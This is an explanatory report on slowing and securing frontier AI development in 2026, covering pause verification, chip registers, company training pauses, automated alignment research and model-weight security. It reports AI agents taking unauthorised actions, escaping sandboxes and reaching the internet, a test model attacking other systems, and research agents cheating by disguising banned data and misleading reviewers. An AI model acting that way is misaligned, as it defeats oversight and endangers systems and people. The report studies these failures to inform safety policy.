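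Congress could also override these laws before they are of any use. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock expect federal law to eventually replace some state rules, and would prefer a single federal standard. But they think Congress should pass that standard before it overrides the state laws, because it passes few laws and might otherwise never fill the gap.

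### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company knows where to find the records and can see warning signs earlier than outside investigators, who usually arrive after an incident. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

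Both pledges are voluntary. The White House accord is also voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News. Each company could make its pledge easier to check by naming the evaluators and publishing their terms of access and start date.

Those terms will largely determine how useful the evaluators are. If the company chooses and pays them, or can remove them at short notice, they may hesitate to report bad news. They also need permission to contact a government agency without asking the company first. Whistleblower laws that cover employees may not cover evaluators, so their contracts or a new law would have to protect them.

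Embedded evaluators would probably cost much less than a public institute, and a few could shorten the lead time for a larger investigation. Five people who already know a company's systems could brief fifty newcomers in the first week of an emergency, but the government would still have to find those newcomers and give somebody the authority to send them in.

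## Tools for slowing frontier AI development

An evaluator inside one AI company can tell whether that company has stopped training a model, but slowing the whole field would require companies in several countries to stop together, and each would need a way to check on the others. The technical and legal means of doing this are called pacing tools. Their supporters compare them to brakes and argue that governments and companies should build them before anyone knows whether they will be needed, because building them after a danger became obvious would take too long.

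The argument for preparing these tools in advance depends on how long they take to set up, which varies greatly. In 2026, individual companies paused some of their training within days or weeks. Arranging to check that a rival in another country has paused would take much longer.

### What the June call and the July letter ask for

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. Favaro and Clark think that AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors, which could make it harder for people to stay in control. They argue that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society, and research on making AI systems do what people intend, would have time to catch up.

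In its June post, Anthropic committed to researching systems that would let developers check each other's pauses, and to organising discussions with policymakers and other companies. It expects it would slow down or pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and it came four months after the company dropped its pledge to pause alone. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause, but it did not ask anyone to pause. Scientific American's summary, that the leading companies should be ready to slow down, was more accurate.

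The July petition, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text. The 1,224 signatories believe the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone. Their only request is that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They name no budget, deadline or responsible agency, and they don't ask any company to slow down now.

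OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. But only a small share of employees had signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to one count that thezvi reproduces, which is based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

Some signatories also have doubts about what they signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that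 a coordinated slowdown could break competition law. A legal exemption for such agreements would be a cheap pacing tool, but a legislature would need time to write it.

### The argument for building the brakes first

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the fullest case for tools to slow AI development. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that making AI systems safe takes time, so in some realistic futures humanity survives only if it slows development. Anyone who accepts this but rejects all restraint is, he argues, in effect planning to die in those futures.

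Carlsmith questions the common reply that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose that a future led by your own country is worth 1, a shared future 0.75, a future led by the rival 0.5, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average value to your own country.

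| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does best to match its rival, slowing if the rival slows and rushing if it rushes, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. With these numbers, slowing is better when the chance that the rival will also slow is above about 46%. Verification is important to the argument because it can raise each country's confidence that the other will slow.

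The result depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If a future led by the rival is worth less than about 0.11, and a shared future is still worth halfway between that and a future the country leads itself, rushing is better even when the rival slows, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Verification would still help, because a country that expected its rival to detect cheating quickly and resume racing could not hope to rush alone. Its choice would be between both slowing and both rushing, and both slowing is still better.

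Slowing AI development has drawbacks even if everyone complies. About 0.75% of people die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe other than AI ending civilisation at roughly 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A first year that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would easily justify the delay. A later year that cut it from 8% to 7.8% would be worthwhile for someone concerned only with civilisation's survival, but not for someone concerned only with people alive today. A pause should therefore be able to end before AI is almost certain to be safe.

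He concludes that a wiser and better coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for several years, and that even a short or imperfect slowdown could help. He doesn't think safety researchers should drop their technical work to campaign for a pause. He sees restraint between countries as the hardest problem. Within one country, a regulator doesn't need to build AI to decide whether a project may proceed, just as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building them.

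### How companies paused in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after their agents took unauthorised actions. Most of the paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds.

| Pause | Scope | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, its own tests briefly, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the riskier training | Most training had resumed by about 1 September, but some environments stayed closed |
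| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI tightened its test environments and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI fixed flaws that its own agents had found, and resumed on 1 October |

Anthropic paused some AI training after three incidents that it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It used the pause to build a classifier that automatically checks what a model is doing during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some high-risk environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand, and that others needed an improved version of the classifier. Partial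 reopening is sensible because it lets a company resume the safer work first.

OpenAI said its August pause did not cover smaller training runs and evaluations, which it used to check its new safeguards. During the September pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and before resuming training OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

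These pauses show that a company can stop quickly when it wants to, because it needs no one else's permission. They also show how little outsiders can observe. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic likewise described its pause only after most of the training had restarted. Each company decided for itself that its fixes were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in an earlier review, and said in October that they had not verified the company's fixes for those weaknesses.

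A pause of 11 days does little harm to a company's position, but a long pause would harm it. The draft treaty discussed below assumes that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

### How one country could check another

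*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would forbid training it again.

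A low limit is safer but harder to enforce. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic for a modern AI chip, a thousand chips would reach the banned level in under 12 days, and a hundred would reach it in about four months. A single chip would reach the monitored level in about four months. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss many runs that the treaty covers.

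**Chip registers.** A register lists how many AI chips exist, where they are and who owns them. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine compulsory reporting with sales records, electricity use, intelligence gathering, tips from employees and inspections. Starting a register requires no new technology, but it will never be complete, and finding smuggled chips could take years.

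Even an accurate register may also not show who is using the chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access because Chinese customers could rent computing power in data centres outside China. A pause would need records of customers as well as owners.

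Location checks test whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge being sent must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so the estimate is rougher. If a chip already stores a suitable key, its maker may be able to add the check through software. Otherwise the owner would need to attach a separate device, which an uncooperative owner could move away from the chip.

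**Data-centre inspection.** Inspectors can count the chips, compare them with the register and look at how they are connected. This works for chips of any age. Arms control inspectors have long done similar work, including visits at short notice to suspicious sites. AI lacks a trained corps and an agreement that lets foreign inspectors into buildings full of trade secrets. Judging by the UK AI Security Institute, a corps of 100 could take up to three years to build and cost up to £66 million a year.

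**Records of computing work.** An inspector who finds 10,000 chips running still has to find out what they are computing. Scher and colleagues would first determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The operator could keep sealed records of each job, and the inspector could rerun a random sample. If one record in 20 were false, 60 random checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time. This method also works on old chips, but rerunning a job may expose the company's methods to a foreign government. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell whether chips are training a model or running one, because much of this training consists of running the model.

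**Features built into chips.** Carlsmith mentions proposals including chips that connect only to approved partners, chips with a speed limit, and chips that certify which training they have done. These could make cheating much harder, since the record would come from the hardware instead of its owner. But they are the least ready, because engineers would have to design them, test them against determined attackers and then wait for them to replace existing chips.

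That wait is long even in a fast-growing market. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has the feature. Half of all chips would still lack it after one year, and one in eight would after three years. A later start also leaves more chips without the feature in use. The case for early work on chip features is therefore stronger than the case for hiring all the inspectors now.

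**Staff interviews.** Researchers can improve AI methods without using many chips, so Scher and colleagues propose interviewing staff and protecting those who report violations. Interviews don't depend on the chips and could begin within months once governments agreed on access. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so that year would be 87% for a team of 200 and 39% for a team of 50. The chances would be much lower where the state runs the project and punishes informers.

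The times in the table are rough judgements, measured from a decision to fund the work. Negotiating access could take longer than any of them.

| Method | What it shows | State in 2026 | Time to ready | Cost to ready | Works on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Number, place and owner of chips | Familiar methods, but no worldwide register | About a year for declared chips | Low | Yes, but some will be missing |
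| Location check | Where a chip is | Partly a software problem | One to two years | Low to moderate | Some |
| Inspection | Whether the site matches the register | Well tested for weapons | One to three years | Tens of millions of pounds a year | Yes |
| Computing records | What the chips did | Research stage for use between rivals | One to three years | Moderate | Mostly |
| Built-in features | What the chips did, with less trust in the owner | Proposals and early designs | Several years, plus replacement | High | Few |
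| Interviews | Hidden projects and research | Ready in principle | Months | Low | Yes |

Combining verification methods would help because a cheat would have to defeat several at once. A company that falsified its computing records, for example, would still have to explain its electricity use and rely on its staff to keep quiet. Even so, Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that verification for earlier treaties took decades to build. Drafting treaty text, inspection manuals and conflict-of-interest rules in advance would cost almost nothing and save months.

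### How long a pause could last

A pause would also weaken with time, even with good verification. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, somebody with 10% of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and somebody with 1% could do so in about four and a half. The estimate is very uncertain, and the range for the 10% case is roughly a year and a half to four years. Progress would probably slow if most researchers stopped, but AI systems that do research might speed it up.

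The treaty's limits would need to change too. After two years at the same rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would perform like one of 8 × 10²⁴ today, so the coalition would have to cut the limit to an eighth to keep the ban equally strict. After about four and a half years, the ban would start where monitoring starts now, and enforcement would have to reach very small groups of chips.

Policing the research itself might stop this, but Carlsmith finds the surveillance it would require frightening. He thinks a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they say that progress in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

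Ending a pause safely is also difficult between rivals. If the United States wanted to resume training, an international body would have to examine its safety evidence, which might include its most valuable methods. American officials would expect Chinese staff to pass these on, and Chinese officials would have the same fear about American staff. Countries could share their methods, but then the leader would lose its lead. Countries would be reluctant to join a pause with no agreed way to end it.

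### Talks and preparations by the end of 2026

Governments have begun to talk about some of these problems, but the measures they have announced are narrower than a pacing system. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

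The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. In his speech at the same summit, Trump opposed any international regulation that would restrain the technology. Details of the warning channel still needed work, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

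The reported results of these meetings include no money for verification research, no joint trial and no way for either country to check the other's training runs. A warning channel costs little, though, and could shorten the time between an incident and a joint decision. Shared testing methods might also help the two countries agree on what should trigger a pause. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

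Companies have promised to help, but most of this work is also at an early stage. Anthropic's research institute has committed to working on verification, and OpenAI hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) goes further than the employees' letter by calling on the companies themselves to negotiate a joint pacing framework immediately and let independent third parties verify it. The framework could start with the American companies, which already share a legal system, so it would be easier to try than one between rival states.

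### Objections to prepared brakes

Some critics think calls to slow AI development mainly serve the companies making them. Anthropic published its post days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, argued that the company wants people to discuss an option it does not plan to use. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, complained that Anthropic warns of disaster while racing ahead and wants the government to save people from Anthropic itself. Both remarks appear in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*.

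The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on new training would stop newcomers from catching up while the leaders went on selling their existing models. But it would also stop the leaders' next models, and slower rivals could use the time to close the gap. The signatories also work for companies that compete fiercely with each other, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026). Companies could best answer the criticism by accepting checks on their own chips and records before asking for checks on anyone else. The tools could be worth having even if the companies' motives are selfish.

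Others think the danger is too small or speculative to justify the effort. The holding rule can be applied to a sceptic's low estimates too. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that needs a pause is 0.1% over ten years, or about 0.01% a year, and that the tools would be used in time and work in one case out of ten. A programme costing $100 million a year would then be worthwhile only if the gain from averting the catastrophe exceeded $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's yearly output. A sceptic could accept that a true catastrophe would meet that threshold, but the result depends on multiplying several guesses by a very large loss. Support from people worried about other dangers, such as a sudden loss of jobs or a military race, makes the case less dependent on one forecast.

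The tools could also do harm, because a register of chips, combined with hardware that connects only to approved partners, would give whoever controlled it power over other countries' economies. Beijing has an immediate reason to worry. The United States already restricts chip sales to keep its lead, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rules. An American proposal to track every chip would look to Beijing like a way to enforce those restrictions better. Neither country is likely to accept a register that only the other can read.

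Carlsmith shares some of these worries. He most fears that international restraint would push AI development into a single project, or rely on one dominant military power to enforce it. He also thinks democracies might lose a lead that would matter greatly if an authoritarian government later used AI to entrench itself. Dividing control among several bodies, requiring them to publish what they do and setting expiry dates for their powers would reduce the danger but not remove it, and the tools that make a pause credible also make abuse more effective.

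A final group of critics fears that preparation will take the place of action. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed the letter's admission that society may need to buy time but thought it understated the danger. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether it had a small or a large chance of killing everyone on it. He also doubted that better security and oversight could contain self-improving machines.

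Supporters can reply that an international halt would also need chip registers and inspectors, so the work is useful whichever side is right about timing. But preparation can become an excuse for delay if nobody sets a date for finishing it. Scher and colleagues warn that a later agreement may be harder to verify as chips spread and their supply becomes less concentrated. To show they are serious, governments could start registering newly made chips this year and invite inspectors into a few volunteer data centres. Companies that share Soares's view could slow their own riskiest training without waiting for either step.

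## Safety research, computing power and security inside AI companies

The time a company gains by slowing its riskiest training is useful only if the company can do something with it. Suppose an alarming incident persuades its directors to spend whatever is needed on safety research, computing power for that research, and protecting its models from theft. Some of this work would speed up within days, but some would take years however much the company spent.

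### Research that more people can speed up

A safety programme might take the present team 24 months. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a team ten times larger could finish in 24 × (0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 4.6 months. If half must be done in sequence, the larger team would need about 13 months, and no team could finish in less than 12. Money that arrives after a warning therefore helps most with work that can be divided among more people, so the sequential steps have to start early.

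Safety tests on a new model are easy to divide among many people. So is the work of fixing a fault that researchers can already measure, because they can try different fixes at once and test which ones work. If each independent attempt had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed. Working out how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check is harder to divide, because each idea depends on what researchers learned from the last one, and they may not recognise a good answer when they see it.

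Even divisible work needs people to judge the results. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments, the tasks its models practise on, faster than its staff could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide whether each flag was right, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a real fault. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and restored them only after fixing them. A company that multiplied its tests after a warning without adding reviewers would probably face the same backlog.

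### AI agents that fix known faults

AI agents might provide much of the extra labour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten faults in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying harmful requests that arrive in disguise. For each fault, the work went as follows:

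1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or learned from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
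5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
6. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. When the agents tried to improve results on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others, so the variety of tests mattered as much as the number of agents.

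Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

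Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between the agents and the human researchers. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips.

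At that price a company could run thousands of agents after a warning, but their attempts would not be independent. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own more honest answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used one family of methods. Chen and colleagues got more original proposals by having another model reject unoriginal ones. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method did much better against power seeking but worse against flattery.

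Another experiment was closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on safety, against 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

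The largest limit is that somebody must already have a test for the fault. Some dangerous behaviour is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it, and some appears only when agents work for days. Hundreds of agents cooperating over a long weekend, as they did against Hugging Face, would be difficult to reproduce in a half-hour experiment. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their fixes still worked after extensive further training on other tasks.

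Researchers can sometimes build a test quickly once an incident has shown them what to look for. By 31 August, a month after disclosing its own incidents, Anthropic had tested a model it had deliberately trained on 80 faulty environments. In simulations that drew on the summer's events, the model broke out of its test area and attacked other systems. The company's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic could run these tests within weeks because it already had the researchers, the faulty environments and the simulation tools.

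### Saving effort for stronger AI systems

If AI agents can do safety research cheaply, a company might do better to prepare for them than to do the research itself. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* proposes that a company spend most of its safety resources on preparing to use more capable AI systems for safety work later.

Preparing to use AI agents for safety research can be worth much more than doing the research directly. Suppose 100 researchers could do 200 researcher-years of work over the next two years, and agents will then do the work of 10,000 researchers for three months, or 2,500 researcher-years. If preparation raises the useful share of the agents' work by more than eight percentage points, it is worth more than everything the researchers could have done directly.

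Preparation would mean writing and checking tests, building monitors that catch cheating, training people to review the agents' work and securing the chips needed for all of this. Keeping the agents themselves on standby costs almost nothing, because the company is developing them anyway. The tests need upkeep, since a task that exposes a fault in one model may be too easy for the next. Chen and colleagues found that starting from human ideas gave the agents no advantage over starting from their own, which suggests that people may contribute more by writing tests than by suggesting fixes.

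The objection is that this help would arrive at the most dangerous moment. Systems good enough to do difficult safety research are probably also good enough to speed up AI development, and perhaps to deceive the people supervising them. A company that had put off its own research would then have little else to rely on. If the three months shrank to two weeks, the agents in the example would provide about 380 researcher-years, and preparation would have to raise the useful share by more than half to be worthwhile. Two weeks might also be too short for any research that has to be done in sequence.

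The agents may not be trustworthy either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 monitored attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, but some tried to disguise banned training data or mislead the reviewer. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts. However, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined system could tamper with the scoring or hide its failures.

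Using many agents at once is part of the appeal of AI labour, but it could make this worse. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so AI labour may be harder to trust at scale.

Supporters can answer that a company does not need to trust an agent if it can check the agent's results, and that an older, better understood model can work on its successor, as Sonnet 5 did. Both answers are good for faults with reliable tests, but much weaker for research that people cannot easily judge. In such research, an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed, as Bowkis and co-authors argue in a 2026 paper that Chen and colleagues cite.

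Anthropic's blog also provides some evidence on a more open problem, describing agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This research question is relevant to how people might oversee systems smarter than themselves, but the agents could still run experiments and measure their progress.

How much a company should save for later therefore depends on how much of the necessary safety work people will be able to check. If they can check most of it, heavy preparation makes sense. If the hardest problems are in the part they can't check, the company should have people working on those problems now, because a larger budget or more agents probably won't solve them in a few months.

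### Computing power and the 20% promise

A company can move computing power from one project to another within hours or days, because the chips are already running and engineers only have to stop one set of jobs and start another. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, it could in principle have given those chips to safety researchers.

Fixing known faults in small models takes little computing power. At half an hour each, the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues monitored would need about 800 hours of training on a single chip, or about eight hours on a hundred, plus the time for testing. Work on the largest models and experiments in which agents run for days need far more. A company would most want these larger experiments after a serious incident, when its product and training teams would be asking for the same chips.

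OpenAI's experience shows how weak a promise of computing power can be. In July 2023 the company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

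The promise might have meant less than it seemed to, even if OpenAI had kept it. The 20% was a share of the computing power the company had in 2023. If its total computing power had tripled each year, the same chips would have been about 2% of the total two years later. The pledge also named no outsider who could check how many chips the team was using.

A company could create a better reserve by setting aside a stated number of chip-hours, or a share of its current total, naming a person who could claim it, and regularly publishing how much the safety teams had used. Until the safety teams needed the chips, the company could use them for other jobs that staff can interrupt and restart, so the yearly cost of holding the reserve would mostly be the cost of the interruptions.

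The difficult part is w, the chance that somebody calls the chips back in time. An executive who needs them for a product launch has a strong reason to make the safety team wait another month. A company could reduce this risk by letting a board committee or an outside evaluator release the reserve without the executive's consent. It should also test the arrangement occasionally, since a safety team that has never used ten thousand chips will waste many of them in its first weeks.

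### Theft that nobody can reverse

Security differs from research and computing power because starting late can lose most of the benefit. A model's weights are files, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals. The owner may not notice the theft, and cannot recall the copy or stop the thief from making more.

Running a stolen copy is also cheap. RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per 750 words, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. The thief needs chips and the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that the thief can then remove the company's safety training. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

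A vaccine factory that opens late still protects people who have not yet fallen ill, but improving security after a model is stolen protects only later models. Although the stolen model will lose commercial value as newer models surpass it, if it can help someone design a weapon, it will still be able to do so years later.

RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that each should stop.

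| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tightly limited access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
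| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Hardware limits on outgoing data work because model weights are large files. If a model takes up two terabytes and its storage site can send out only one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than six years.

The same approach does not protect the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that an employee could give some of it away in a brief conversation. A company that secured its weights could still lose ideas that would help a rival train a similar model.

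### How long the highest level would take

Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry effort, thought that most leading companies were completing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a researcher's blog post, estimates that they had broadly reached SL3 by mid-2026 and that Anthropic had a few SL4 measures in place. Together, these estimates suggest that companies advanced about one level in a year, but both are informal, and the remaining levels are much harder to reach.

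Recent lapses also show that a general rating can hide weak points. In March 2026 a faulty setting revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company announced it, and the company also exposed the source code of its programming tool by mistake. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in several areas, beginning with security.

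No company could reach SL5 in a few months, however much it spent. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that some of the work might take years and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year American government programme. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), concentrates on the security measures that take longest to put in place. A company needs buildings that block electronic eavesdropping, networks with no connection to the outside world, and chips that keep model weights encrypted except inside the chip itself. Manufacturers take years to develop such chips, and a company can't add the feature later if it didn't ask for it during the design stage. The company also needs thoroughly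 vetted staff, and the vetting may require powers that only a government has.

The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to work at that level now. This would make the preparations a real option, and it could greatly reduce the risk of theft. For example, if a state has a 20% chance each year of stealing a valuable model at a company's present level of security, the chance of theft before the company reaches SL5 is about 49% if the switch takes three years after a warning and about 11% if it takes six months.

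Nevo suggests a cheaper way to shorten the dangerous period. The government would fund small pilot sites that can run a model but not train one, before anyone builds full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. If a company found after training that a model was too dangerous to leave on its ordinary systems, it could move the weights to a pilot site and delete its other copies. The company would lose most of the model's income while the model stayed there, because a small site can serve few customers. A pilot would also train staff and uncover design mistakes, which makes it much more useful than a feasibility study for the larger site.

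One of the two main doubts about preparing for SL5 is whether it would work. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, which would give a far better idea of readiness, q, than a list of completed measures.

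The other question is whether companies could tolerate using it. Strict separation of information slows research, and Thiergart considers government clearance too slow for an industry with so many foreign staff. The company would also be paying for protection that mostly benefits other people. If a stolen model helps somebody attack a hospital, the company suffers only a fraction of the harm, so its estimate of the gain, G, will be too low. Rivals that spend less on security can also move faster. Both problems are reasons for governments to pay for some of the preparations or to require them.

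### Anthropic's move of 150 engineers

Anthropic's security drive in 2026 gives some idea of how much a company can improve with the people it already has. In early April, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were running AI agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle.

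Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of two and a half months on this, they did about 31 person-years of work.

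The reassigned engineers reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic that had not been approved, retired old configurations and improved the monitoring of individual machines. These are known measures that good engineers can carry out once they have the time. Reassigning more engineers could not have produced a new kind of chip or a shielded building by the summer.

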